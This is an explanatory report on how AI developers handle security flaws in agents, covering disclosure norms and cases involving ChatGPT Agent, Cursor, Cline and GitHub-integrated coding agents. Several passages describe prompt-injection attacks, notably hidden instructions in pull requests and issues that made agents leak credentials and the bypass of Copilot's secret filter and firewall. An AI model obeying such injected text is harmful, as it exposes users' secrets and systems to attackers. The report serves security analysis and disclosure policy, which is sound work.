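# What AI developers owe users and researchers when their agents have known security flaws

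## How software flaws are reported, and why AI agents do not fit the usual process

An agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or browsing the web, as well as answer questions. Coding agents edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Browser agents open pages and fill in forms, often in a browser where the user is already logged in to email and bank accounts. Several AI companies sell these agents, and some have released them with security weaknesses that their staff knew about and could not fully remove. Security researchers and software vendors have spent some thirty years working out what a vendor should do about a known weakness and whom it should tell, but they developed those customs for ordinary software, and the customs don't suit agents well.

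The two attacks that matter most here are prompt injections and jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or a comment, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. Public catalogues of software weaknesses now list this problem. According to *CWE 1427*, an entry hosted by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, language models treat every instruction as legitimate, so they often cannot pick out the malicious ones. In a jailbreak, the user gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. Some jailbreaks work for one narrow task, while universal jailbreaks work across a wide range of blocked requests. According to CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, jailbreaking may have a different root cause from prompt injection and may need a separate entry.

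The more important difference between prompt injection and jailbreaks is who gets hurt. In a prompt injection, the attacker is an outsider and the victim is normally the user, whose files, messages or money the agent can reach. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and the harm falls on third parties, such as people whose computers he breaks into with the model's help. There is some overlap, since an attacker who controls an agent can also send mail in its user's name and harm the recipients. Still, warning users helps against prompt injection, because a user who learns that a browser agent is vulnerable can keep it away from her bank account. It does little against jailbreaks, whose victims may never have heard of the product.

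### The steps of coordinated disclosure

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to the vendor and publishing it once it is fixed or an agreed period has passed. No single set of rules governs it, and practice varies, but the usual process is much the same everywhere.

In the usual process, a researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor. This starts the embargo, an agreed period during which both sides keep the flaw secret. The embargo protects users by keeping attackers from learning of the flaw from the person who found it. To give researchers a reason to report flaws rather than sell them or post them online, many vendors run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws under set rules. Some also offer safe harbour, a promise not to take legal or account action against researchers who test in good faith. Without that promise, a researcher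 who tests a product may risk a lawsuit or lose the account she works from.

The vendor's staff then triage the report by trying to reproduce the problem, deciding whether it is real and within the programme's scope, and ranking it against other reports. Good triage helps users by keeping engineers focused on the dangerous flaws. A wrong rejection can stop the rest of the process. The researcher can then appeal to the bounty platform, publish on her own, or turn to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a federally funded group at Carnegie Mellon University that takes reports to vendors and publishes its own notes. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* explains that its staff check a report before accepting it and may turn down a valid one because its severity is low or they are short of time.

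Triage commonly produces a CVSS score, a standard severity rating from 0 to 10. An administrator with a hundred updates waiting can install the fix for a flaw rated 9.8 today and leave the fix for one rated 3.1 until the weekend. But severe bugs are no easier for attackers to find than mild ones. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) gives this as a reason why her team, Google's Project Zero, ignores severity when it sets publication dates for the previously unknown vulnerabilities it finds.

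The vendor then fixes the flaw, which for ordinary software means releasing a patch. The patch protects nobody until it reaches the user's machine. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, describes a delay that users rarely hear about, in which a chip maker has finished a patch but device makers have not yet built it into their own updates. Online services avoid this delay because the vendor changes its own servers and users have nothing to install, but users also get no sign that anything has changed.

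A CVE identifier is a public catalogue number for one vulnerability. Many of the organisations that issue these numbers are vendors covering their own products, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). Users and automated scanners can use the number to check whether a company's machines or their own are exposed, and people discussing a bug can use it to confirm that they mean the same one. If a vendor that can issue numbers declines to do so, CERT/CC will assign one to eligible cases that it coordinates, under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

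The security advisory is the part most users would read. The vendor uses it to announce that a product has a flaw, which versions are affected, and what users should do. If no patch exists yet, the vendor can still tell users to switch a feature off.

Finally, the researcher or the coordinator publishes the details. Users get an account of the flaw that the vendor did not write, and other researchers can test whether the patch works. The planned publication also gives the vendor a deadline. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared way to report AI flaws, cites evidence that disclosure by outsiders has greatly sped up the release of patches. The order of the last steps can vary. In CERT/CC's sequence, publication comes first, then the CVE record, then an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database.

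### From full disclosure to deadlines

CERT/CC dates from November 1988, when the Morris worm had just spread across the early internet and the US defence research agency DARPA wanted a group to coordinate the response to such incidents. Supporters of full disclosure objected to private reporting and wanted researchers to publish everything to everyone as early as possible. They argued that customers cannot demand a patch for a flaw they have never heard of, and that attackers may already know about it. In 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, attacked full disclosure as "information anarchy". Its opponents argued that most users can do nothing with the details until a patch exists, while an unskilled attacker can do a lot with them. The security writer Bruce Schneier was still defending full disclosure in 2007.

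Much of this dispute depends on how often two people find the same flaw. An embargo keeps a flaw from attackers if rediscovery is rare, but if it is common, attackers are likely to find the flaw anyway and the embargo mostly keeps users from learning about it.

As a compromise, CERT/CC (2000) announced that from 9 October of that year it would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. Government Technology reported at the time that it would still withhold exploit code. CERT/CC still uses the 45-day deadline. It justifies the deadline by saying that a large organisation already finds it tough to meet, and that if nobody offers responsible publication, people who find flaws feel they have to go public to force the vendor to act.

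The better-known deadline is 90 days, which Project Zero made prominent. Google created the team in 2014, and by 2020 vendors were fixing 97.7 per cent of the flaws it reported within the deadline, according to Security Magazine. Google adopted the same deadline company-wide. In 2021 Project Zero added 30 days for users to install the patch. Under this *90+30 policy*, if a vendor patched a flaw on day 47, Project Zero published the details on day 77. If the vendor had not patched it by day 90, the team normally published them then. In July 2025 the team began a further trial in which, within about a week of each report, it would name the vendor, the product and the deadline but give no technical detail. The public would then know that a flaw existed while the means of exploiting it stayed under embargo.

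By late 2026 AI models had made rediscovery more likely. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in targets where it used to find a few a year, and that attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost at once. The team therefore dropped the extra month, and from 13 November 2026 it publishes on a set date whether or not the vendor has fixed the bug. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gave a rising rate of rediscovery as a reason for shortening the AI company's own deadlines. The policy covers flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software, but sets no timetable for flaws that outsiders find in Anthropic's own model, Claude.

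| Policy | When details come out | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days after the initial report, patch or no patch | Earlier for active exploitation; later where the remedy means changing a standard or a core part of an operating system |
| Project Zero, as Silvanovich announced it | 90 days after the report; 60 days from 2 February 2027; 30 days from 3 January 2028 | Flaws under active attack, details already public, a vendor's request for publication, and rare cases such as some hardware flaws |
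| Anthropic, for flaws it reports to others | 90 days now; for reports from 1 January 2027, 30 days if severity is high or critical and 45 days otherwise | Seven days under active exploitation; a negotiated date for software that is hard to update |

### Where a model breaks the process

These deadlines assume that somebody can fix the flaw, which is true of only some flaws in agents. A product-level flaw lies in the ordinary software around the model, such as a permission check that the program skips, and a code change can remove it. A model-level flaw lies in how the model itself behaves, such as an agent's tendency to obey text on a web page. Developers can make a model-level flaw rarer but usually cannot remove it with one patch.

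The chip maker NVIDIA argues in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* that CVE identifiers exist to track discrete, fixable weaknesses, and that a number for a model's weakness to hostile input would only restate something true of every model. It compares a model to a database, which is working as designed when it answers a malicious query, and places the fault with the application that passed the query on. NVIDIA allows a possible exception for a model that someone has deliberately corrupted in training, since that model is a specific object that people can track. According to CVE Board minutes, the programme's AI working group leans the same way. It thinks most AI flaws arise in applications, and it has drafted a playbook on when AI flaws should get CVE numbers.

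NVIDIA is right about the purpose of a catalogue number, but its argument does much less to establish who is responsible for a flaw. A company that sells an agent has often built both the model and the application, so moving the fault from one to the other leaves it with the same company. The database comparison is also weaker than it looks, because programmers can dependably separate a query from the data inside it but have no equally dependable way to separate instructions from data in a language model.

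The definition of a vulnerability does not clearly exclude model-level flaws. The CVE Program's definition includes behaviours that let someone violate an "implicit security policy", which is broad enough to cover an agent that takes orders from strangers. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) cites a CERT/CC vulnerability note that covers a whole technique. The note describes machine-learning classifiers trained by gradient descent, a standard method, as open to arbitrary misclassification. The difficulty lies in carrying out the steps of the usual reporting process.

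Fixing a flaw in an AI model is less clear-cut than fixing one in ordinary software, where version 2.3 has the faulty line and version 2.4 does not. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that models have no distinct exploited and non-exploited states, and that a remedy may mean retraining the model, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose. An embargo that lasts until the fix therefore has no natural end, and an advisory has no safe version to recommend. Most consumer models run as online services, so users cannot see which version they have, and outsiders cannot reproduce the original problem after a change on the server. Project Zero's new rule would at least set an end date, because publication no longer depends on whether the bug is judged to be fixed. But the rule is meant to make vendors patch sooner. Where no patch would fully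 resolve the flaw, a deadline can at most push the vendor to warn users or remove some of the agent's permissions.

Results also vary from run to run. An attack that fails on the first attempt may work on the fourth, so testers report an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that succeed against a system under stated conditions. This variation disrupts triage, which depends on reproducing what the researcher saw. Cattell and colleagues use the example of a spam filter. A vendor learns very little from one missed email, since everyone expects some errors, but an easy way to get past the filter is worth reporting. Many cases will fall between these two, and in those a vendor can reject a valid report on statistical grounds that no outsider can check. A single severity score is also little help to users if it doesn't indicate whether the attack works half the time or once in a thousand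 attempts.

A third problem is that after a developer trains a model to refuse a reported attack, or adds a filter to block it, a different wording with the same effect may still get through. Under the CVE Program's rules, the ability to bypass an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific bug. This makes sense for a virus scanner, but for an agent it could exclude a way past the user's main defence. The rules also require numbering authorities to separate vulnerabilities by whether each can be fixed independently, which is hard to apply to agents. If a filter against one wording counts as a fix, every wording might deserve its own number. But if the real cause is that the model cannot tell instructions from data, all the wordings exploit a single vulnerability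 that nobody can fix.

When a flaw affects several companies' products, it can be hard to know whom to tell. This happens in ordinary computing. The processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre stayed under embargo for about seven months, and Project Zero made exceptions for them. It may be much more common with AI models. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who asked them where to report flaws that implicated several developers. Often the answer was to fill in several different forms. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even where the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres that would send each report to the organisations subscribing to news of a given model or type of harm. That would help, but each extra recipient makes it harder to keep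 an embargo and to agree on when it should end.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had already raised the question of what "patching" would mean for an AI system. It also suggested that such systems should perhaps be presumed vulnerable until proven secure, to the point where private disclosure would be unnecessary. For agents, that goes too far. Agents are widely known to be vulnerable to prompt injection, but most attackers may not yet know of a working attack on a particular product, and the vendor may be able to limit the damage before they learn of it.

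### A wider word than "vulnerability"

Cattell and colleagues proposed the term "flaw" instead of "vulnerability". They defined a flaw as any unexpected model behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design. They thought "vulnerability" was too narrow because the definition then in use required a weakness that someone could exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. Their main concern was bias and similar harms. A model can treat one group of people worse than another without any attacker or data leak. Jailbreaks also fit the older definition poorly, because a model may give dangerous information to the wrong person without any computer system being compromised.

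The definition proposed by Cattell and colleagues has a weakness when applied to AI agents, because the vendor writes the intent and the scope. The scope exists mainly to exclude known issues that the vendor does not intend to fix, or cannot fix, within a year, and one of the sample entries excludes prompt injection for a model without protections. A developer could therefore exclude its most serious weakness. The scheme provides some defence against this through an independent panel that hears appeals and a clause that widens the scope to cover whatever many people actually use the model for.

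Longpre and colleagues keep the word "flaw" but define it with less reliance on the vendor's documents. They define it as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone or something to violate an explicit or implicit policy about safety, security or other undesirable effects. Including implicit policies is useful because someone who asks an agent to summarise her mail has an unstated policy that it should not forward the mail to strangers, even if the documentation lists this as a known limitation. This definition seems better for agents, but nobody has to accept a report because of it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, found that vendors' policies exclude some model-level flaws relatively often.

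The vocabulary for describing these flaws exists, but developers' obligations remain unsettled. The disputes of 2025 and 2026 concern three questions, the first of which is what a developer's security team must prevent. It is hard to demand an agent that never follows a hidden instruction if nobody knows how to build one. It is reasonable to demand that developers patch ordinary bugs quickly, and probably also that they strictly limit what an agent can do once an attack has succeeded.

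Every product carries some residual risk, the risk that remains after its safeguards are in place, and buyers of ordinary software accept that without much thought. A company that releases an agent after measuring how often attacks on it succeed is in a less familiar position, because the buyer may not know that rate.

The hardest question is probably what the company must disclose, and to whom. Users need to hear about a prompt injection flaw in time to change what they let the agent do, even if no patch is coming. The people put at risk by a jailbreak can do little with a warning, and it is more useful to tell other developers whose models share the flaw, and perhaps a government. Legislators have started to set deadlines for some of these disclosures, as in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Where no such law applies, the decision is still largely up to the company.

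## Fixable bugs in agent products: ChatGPT Agent and Cursor

A company that sells an agent has little excuse for leaving a flaw unfixed when a code change would remove it. Companies handle such flaws very differently. In July 2025, US government testers found a way to take over sessions of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day. That December, the security firm Mindgard told Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, that the Windows version would run a program planted in a project folder. Seven months later, Cursor had not given Mindgard a date for a fix, and Mindgard published the details.

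### ChatGPT Agent

The testers worked for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. The arrangement was voluntary. OpenAI signed an agreement with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024 and later renegotiated it, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. OpenAI reports in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) that CAISI's staff received early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped them understand its architecture, and that they attacked the product after its release. They probably knew more about the system than most attackers would, but the flaws they found were in the version people were using.

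ChatGPT Agent had two ordinary software vulnerabilities that nobody had reported before. At first the testers thought neither was useful to an attacker, because the product's other security measures would block an attack. They then got past those measures by combining the two vulnerabilities with agent hijacking, which means using prompt injection to take control of an agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it could have let a skilled attacker remotely control the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where she had logged in. OpenAI did not publish the number of attempts behind the success rate. If attempts are independent, an attacker who tried twice would have about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once.

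A reviewer who saw only the two conventional flaws could reasonably have rated them harmless, as CAISI's own experts did at first, and one who saw only the hijacking might have dismissed it as something all language models are prone to. Anyone who triages reports about an agent should therefore assume that attackers can sometimes steer it, and consider how useful a conventional bug would be to an attacker who has done so.

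OpenAI has not described the repair. It presumably removed the conventional software flaws, because nobody knows how to train a model in a day to resist hijacking. If so, an attack that relies partly on a flaw in the model can still be fixed quickly, as long as it also relies on a conventional software flaw.

Nearly all of this comes from OpenAI. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) is a short notice confirming that CAISI helped the two companies identify security issues, and it refers readers to the companies' posts for details. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), does much the same. UK AISI was testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in the same period. The agencies presumably don't dispute an account they recommend to readers, but the success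 rate and repair time are still OpenAI's figures.

An agreement with a government agency probably helps a report reach the right engineer, but OpenAI has also acted quickly on reports from private firms. The security company Aurascape said in a press release that it reported a flaw in ChatGPT's agent mode on 4 August 2025, and that OpenAI confirmed it the same day and patched it within two weeks. Townsend, in SecurityWeek, describes a flaw that could leave a hidden agent taking an attacker's orders by email. The firm Zenity reported it in June 2026, and OpenAI accepted the report within a day and fixed the flaw within four days of receiving it. Firms have good reason to publicise cases that ended well, but these two show that a large AI company can repair an agent product in days when its staff accept that something is wrong.

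OpenAI told the public about CAISI's findings on 12 September 2025, roughly two months after the tests. Waiting for the fix was reasonable, since ChatGPT Agent is an online service and a warning in July would have been out of date within a day. However, OpenAI did not say in its post whether it had looked for earlier misuse. A user whose accounts an attacker had entered before the fix would still want to know that.

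### Cursor

Cursor's flaw was simpler. When the editor loaded a project, it looked for Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, in several places, including the project folder. A stranger could therefore publish a project containing a malicious program with Git's name. According to Mindgard's *Cursor 0day*, Cursor on Windows would run that program without asking as soon as a developer opened the folder, and would keep running it while the project stayed open. The program had the developer's privileges, so it could read her source code and passwords. This was a product-level flaw because no AI model was involved. Developers of other tools had met the same weakness years before and knew to fix it by looking for Git only in trusted locations.

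Mindgard emailed Cursor's published security address on 15 December 2025, the day it found the flaw, and wrote again three days later. Cursor's policy, published on its *Security* page, is to acknowledge reports within five business days, but Mindgard heard nothing for a month. On 13 January it asked publicly on LinkedIn for a contact at Cursor, and two days later Cursor's chief information security officer replied. He explained that an automated step had failed to invite Mindgard to Cursor's private bug bounty on HackerOne, a platform that runs such programmes for companies.

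Mindgard resubmitted the report through HackerOne, where it was rejected a day later as "informative" (a label for reports with no security impact) and out of scope. Mindgard objected, and HackerOne reproduced the flaw and reopened the report the same day. On 20 January HackerOne confirmed that Cursor had the details.

After that Cursor stopped answering. Mindgard asked for updates on 16 February, 3 March and 1 April, and wrote directly to Cursor's security chief on 17 March. HackerOne also contacted Cursor but had no news. On 1 June Mindgard told HackerOne that it intended to publish, and it published on 14 July, 211 days after its first email. Project Zero's usual 90-day disclosure deadline would have passed in mid-March.

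Cursor was handling other reports in those months. On 13 February, it published an advisory for a different Git-related flaw, which another firm had reported and Cursor had fixed (The Hacker News, 2026). Mindgard's first unanswered request for an update came three days later.

Mindgard sells AI security testing, so it gains when an AI company looks careless, and parts of its account should be read with some caution. It gives two counts of the versions Cursor released in the meantime, "197+" and "more than 70", on the same page without explaining the difference. It last tested the flaw on 30 April, in version 3.2.16, as its founder Peter Garraghan confirmed to The Hacker News. When Mindgard published 75 days later, Cursor had reached version 3.11. These problems don't weaken the main claim, because HackerOne had reproduced the flaw and Cursor did not deny it.

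### Cursor's reply and the date of the fix

Cursor's first public response was vague. A spokesperson told the magazine Dark Reading that the company was "addressing this", according to It's FOSS's *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users*. On 15 July the company posted a fuller statement on its forum, *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026). It explained that it had judged the report out of scope for its bug bounty under a model of "shared responsibility", in which customers decide which projects, prompts and tools to bring into the editor. It pointed out that the flaw affected only Windows, and only folders that already held a malicious file with one exact name. The company recommended Workspace Trust, a setting that opens unfamiliar folders in a restricted mode, for people who work with untrusted projects, and admitted that it had not followed up with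 Mindgard promptly.

Cursor's position has some merit, since a developer who downloads and builds a stranger's project is running the stranger's code anyway, and no editor can make that safe. But careful developers first open a project to read it and decide whether to run it, and this flaw took that step away from them. Mindgard's reply to Cursor, *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?*, adds that Workspace Trust is off by default and that its restricted mode disables the AI features people buy Cursor for. It also notes that Cursor had not shown that the setting blocked this flaw. Mindgard had not tested that either, but the burden of proof was on Cursor because it was offering the setting as the answer.

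It is unclear when Cursor fixed the flaw. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability*, reports that the company patched it shortly before Mindgard published. A customer on Cursor's forum cited press reports in which a spokesperson dated the fix to 13 July, one day before publication. But Cursor's statement of 15 July promised no change to the software and named no fixed version. In August Cursor updated the statement to say that the editor now ran Git only from a validated location and rejected any copy in the open folder, and it advised users to install version 3.13.25 or later. The flaw may therefore have been gone already when Mindgard announced that it was still there. Users could not tell, and a fresh test by Mindgard in July would have helped them a good deal.

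Other parts of the usual process also came late or from outsiders. VulnCheck, a company that catalogues vulnerabilities, issued the CVE identifier on 17 July. Its entry, *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026), gives the flaw a CVSS score of 8.8, or 8.7 on the newer version of the scale. The entry lists only the version that Mindgard had tested and no safe version, so an administrator could learn from it that the flaw was serious but not whether a recent update had fixed it.

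The customer on the forum had this problem. Their post, *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, explains that their company's security team paused its use of Cursor when the news broke. Their own tests suggested that a recent version was safe, but the team wanted a statement from the vendor, and the only sources they could cite were news articles. Cursor confirmed in the same thread that it had changed the code itself, and called the complaint about its communication fair. A missing advisory can therefore hurt the vendor too, since this customer wanted to keep the product but could not get the evidence to justify it.

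### What a vendor owes when it can fix the flaw

ChatGPT Agent is not an entirely fair standard for Cursor. CAISI already had a working relationship with OpenAI, and OpenAI could change its own servers, whereas Cursor had to ship a new version to people's computers. Few vendors could promise to fix every flaw a stranger reports within one business day. The two cases still support a lower minimum standard. A vendor should have a working inbox, decide what to do about each credible report, give a date for the fix, and warn users if that date slips.

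The inbox is the easiest of these to fix. Automation sometimes fails, so Cursor's failure was forgivable for a few days, but Mindgard's second email should have reached a person. A company can check for this kind of fault by occasionally sending itself a test report.

Cursor conflated two decisions, whether to pay a bounty for a report and whether to fix the product. A company may set whatever rules it likes for spending its own money on bounties, but the decision to fix the product concerns its users' safety, and a fix can be warranted even when a bounty isn't. Cursor did eventually change the code for a report that it had ruled out of scope. Even a plain refusal in January would have been better than silence, because Mindgard could then have appealed, or published without waiting any longer for a fix. Some researchers who report jailbreaks have also received no reply.

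Other vendors have also been slow to act on this kind of bug. In June 2026 the security firm Cymulate published similar findings about several coding tools, which The Hacker News summarised. GitHub paid a bounty but later downgraded the report to low severity, and Google agreed that its tool had the flaw. Neither had released a fix by the time Cymulate published. OpenAI rejected a report about its Codex desktop app, reasoning that anyone who could replace the Git program must already have access to the system. But an attacker didn't need prior access and only had to get a developer to open a downloaded folder. OpenAI had fixed ChatGPT Agent in a day, yet it rejected a conventional bug in another of its agent products. The main difference seems to have been whether its reviewers believed the attack was realistic. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and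 Other AI Agents* (2026) covers another set of findings, from September 2026, about eight related flaws in seven coding agents, and four were still unpatched at publication.

Ninety days looks like a generous deadline for fixing a bug like Cursor's, because the remedy was well known and Cursor can work fast. *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a flaw in Cursor's command-line agent that Manifold Security reported on 20 July 2026, six days after Mindgard's publication. The flaw let a downloaded project run commands before the developer had said whether she trusted it, and Cursor shipped a fix for that part in three days. Some product-level flaws will take longer, such as those where a fix would break customers' existing projects. In those cases the vendor can set a later date and explain why.

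But after that quick repair, Cursor closed Manifold's report as "informative" and published no advisory. One reason it gave was that the attack requires the user to download or open an attacker's project. An earlier Cursor flaw with the same requirement received a CVE identifier and a score of 8.8. According to Manifold, the fix was also incomplete, since the setup commands still ran outside the sandbox that should have confined them. Without an advisory, users had no notice telling them to update or warning them that the update left part of the problem unfixed.

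Cursor could have warned its users before fixing the flaw without telling attackers where to look. Companies sometimes object to early warnings for that reason, and the risk is real when a warning has to describe the flaw. But Cursor believed that Workspace Trust protected people who open unfamiliar projects, so in January it could have checked that the setting worked and then advised all Windows users to switch it on, without mentioning Git. In October 2026, when Cursor found a malicious extension in its marketplace, it published its *Security notice* the same day and promised to contact the affected users, at most 5,000 of them. That decision was easier because the attack was live. A flaw that the company has known about for months and hasn't fixed also deserves a notice, though probably a less detailed one.

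The better objection is that vendors receive more reports than they can handle. Mindgard itself says capable AI models may have overloaded the bounty programmes. If so, some delay is inevitable and reviewers will wrongly reject some valid reports, which is a reason to be patient with a vendor's first answer. But it is a weak defence for Cursor, because HackerOne had already reproduced the flaw and Cursor only had to read the result.

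### Whether publication was the only protection left

Mindgard subtitled its article *When Full Disclosure Becomes the Only Protection Left*. By July it had a strong case for publishing, because it had waited more than twice as long as Project Zero would have and users could act on the information. Mindgard advised individuals to open untrusted projects only in an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine, and showed administrators how to block the planted program across a company's computers. Administrators need the program's name to block it, so a vague warning would not have been enough for them.

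But the details were also unusually useful to attackers. Exploiting the flaw took almost no skill, and a single sentence was enough to explain it. Anyone who read the article could try it on Cursor users who had not read it. However, Cymulate had described the same kind of flaw in other coding tools six weeks earlier, so a competent attacker already had the idea. When the US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed the flaw on 17 July, it also listed a published demonstration but no actual attacks. That assessment came only three days after publication, so it is weak evidence that nobody was harmed later.

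A case from earlier in 2026 shows how publication can go wrong. The security researcher Adnan Khan found a flaw in the system used to build and release the coding agent Cline, which could expose the credentials for publishing new versions. He reported it on 1 January. Cline acknowledges that it did nothing until he went public on 9 February, then removed the vulnerable part within 30 minutes and began replacing the credentials. Its staff deleted the wrong credential, however, and left an exposed one active. On 17 February a third party used that credential to release a tampered version of Cline, which installed a second agent, OpenClaw, on users' machines. Likhith (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, counted about 4,000 downloads in the roughly eight hours before Cline withdrew it.

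The newsletter article *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) asks whether this was full disclosure gone wrong. The dates alone don't settle the question, because someone who attacked eight days after publication may have read about the flaw or found it independently. Either way, most of the blame belongs to Cline, which had 39 days to replace the credentials calmly and check the result. But the case does show that publication can force a rushed repair, which can then fail. The case for publishing full details is also much stronger where users can act on them. A Cursor user who read Mindgard's article could stop opening strangers' projects, whereas Cline's users received the tampered version from the official source and could do little to protect themselves except not install updates.

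Mindgard had other options. Its timeline shows no approach to CERT/CC, which might have taken the case and applied its 45-day deadline. The first sign of a publication date in the timeline is the June message to HackerOne. Mindgard could have set a date in January, when HackerOne confirmed that Cursor had the report. In March, once that date had passed, it could have warned the public that opening an untrusted project in Cursor on Windows was dangerous, and withheld the mechanism for a few more weeks. The flaw was so simple that some attackers would have worked it out from the warning. But users would have been warned four months sooner, and Cursor would have had to answer its customers while most attackers still lacked the details.

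## Three coding agents, three bounties and no public warning

Three days after Mindgard published its article on Cursor, the flaw had a CVE identifier that administrators could look up. On 15 April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan described an attack that worked against three other coding agents, from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. All three companies had paid him for his reports, but none had published an advisory or assigned an identifier.

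GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is a website where programmers store code and work on it together. On a public project, almost anyone can propose a change (a pull request), report a problem (an issue) or leave a comment. A service called GitHub Actions lets the project's maintainers run jobs automatically when any of these arrives, and some of those jobs now run an AI agent. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review looks for security problems in pull requests. Google's Gemini CLI Action works on issues and routine coding tasks. GitHub's own Copilot agent writes code for issues assigned to it.

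*Comment and Control* (Guan, 2026) showed that text in pull requests, issues and comments could make these agents reveal a project's credentials, including its AI model keys and GitHub access tokens. Guan found the problem in Anthropic's agent, then confirmed it in the other two with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. All three were vulnerable because they processed untrusted text in the same runtime as secrets and powerful tools. Maintainers cannot simply keep strangers' text away from such agents, because the agents have to read it to do their work.

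A stranger could start the attack on Anthropic's and Google's agents by opening a pull request or an issue. With Copilot, someone on the project first had to assign the issue to the agent, but that person could not see the instructions hidden in it. Not every project was at risk, because GitHub by default withholds secrets from jobs that start when an outsider proposes a change from their own copy of the project. Some projects override that setting, but Guan does not estimate how many.

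### How the companies handled the reports

Guan reported the flaw to Anthropic through HackerOne in October 2025. His first demonstration only made the agent run a harmless command. According to Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, Anthropic then asked whether the same technique could steal GitHub tokens or Anthropic's own keys, and Guan showed that it could. Asking this was good triage because the answer established how much damage an attacker could do. In November Anthropic raised the severity score from 9.3 to 9.4, near the top of the scale, and paid the bounty. It also blocked the system command Guan had used and updated the security section of the product's documentation.

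Google accepted the report and credited five researchers. Guan later told SecurityWeek (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*) that Google had responded by adding "guardrail prompts", which are further standing instructions to the model, but the agent kept the same tools.

GitHub at first closed its report with the label "informative", which HackerOne had also given Mindgard's report. GitHub's staff called the problem a known issue without significant security risk and said they could not reproduce it. Those two answers are hard to reconcile, because a company that already knows about a problem should be able to recognise a demonstration of it.

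Copilot also had three protections the other two agents lacked: a filter that removed secrets from the agent's environment, a scanner that looked for credentials in the code it submitted, and a firewall. Guan had got past all three. He replied with evidence from GitHub's code that its engineers had built the filter to prevent this kind of theft. GitHub reopened the report and paid him in March 2026, but still called the problem an architectural limitation it had already identified.

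| Company and agent | Severity | Bounty | Response in the product | Notice to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Code Security Review | 9.4, critical | $100 | Blocked one system command | A warning in the documentation |
| Google, Gemini CLI Action | No rating in Guan's account | $1,337 | Added instructions to the model | No advisory |
| GitHub, Copilot agent | No score; first closed as "informative" | $500 | Said it was exploring further restrictions | No advisory |

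Anthropic paid the smallest bounty for the only flaw rated critical. That does little to encourage other researchers, but it matters more to users that Anthropic published no advisory for a flaw its own staff considered critical. GitHub also warned no one, but that was at least consistent with its judgment that the risk was small. None of the three companies answered Lyons's questions, so they have not defended or explained their decisions in her article.

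The repairs were also narrow. Guan told SecurityWeek that an adapted version of the attack on Anthropic's agent should still work in principle, because the agent still had more tools than it needed to review code. He had not attempted a full bypass after the change, so this is a prediction, though a plausible one. If he is right, people running the newest version also needed a warning.

### What users lose without an advisory

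Guan's main complaint concerned users who had pinned an old version. He told Lyons he was certain that some had pinned a vulnerable one and might never find out. Pinning a version means naming it in the project's settings, so that the job keeps running it until somebody edits them. Careful teams do this to protect themselves from tampered releases like the one that reached Cline's users in February 2026. But pinning also keeps out security fixes, so these teams depend on someone telling them when to update.

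Without an identifier, companies' scanners have nothing to match, as The Next Web explained in *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. A security team also has no number to put in its records, so a warning that one engineer reads in the news may not reach anyone else.

A later flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's main coding agent, shows how a CVE identifier can help people who use an agent through another company's product. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163, and the CVE record lists the earlier versions it affected. The software company Red Hat then disclosed in its own entry, *CVE-2026-54316*, that its product OpenShift Dev Spaces included version 2.1.138 and that it had deferred the fix. Red Hat's customers could act on this information, and many of them may not have known that the product contained Claude Code.

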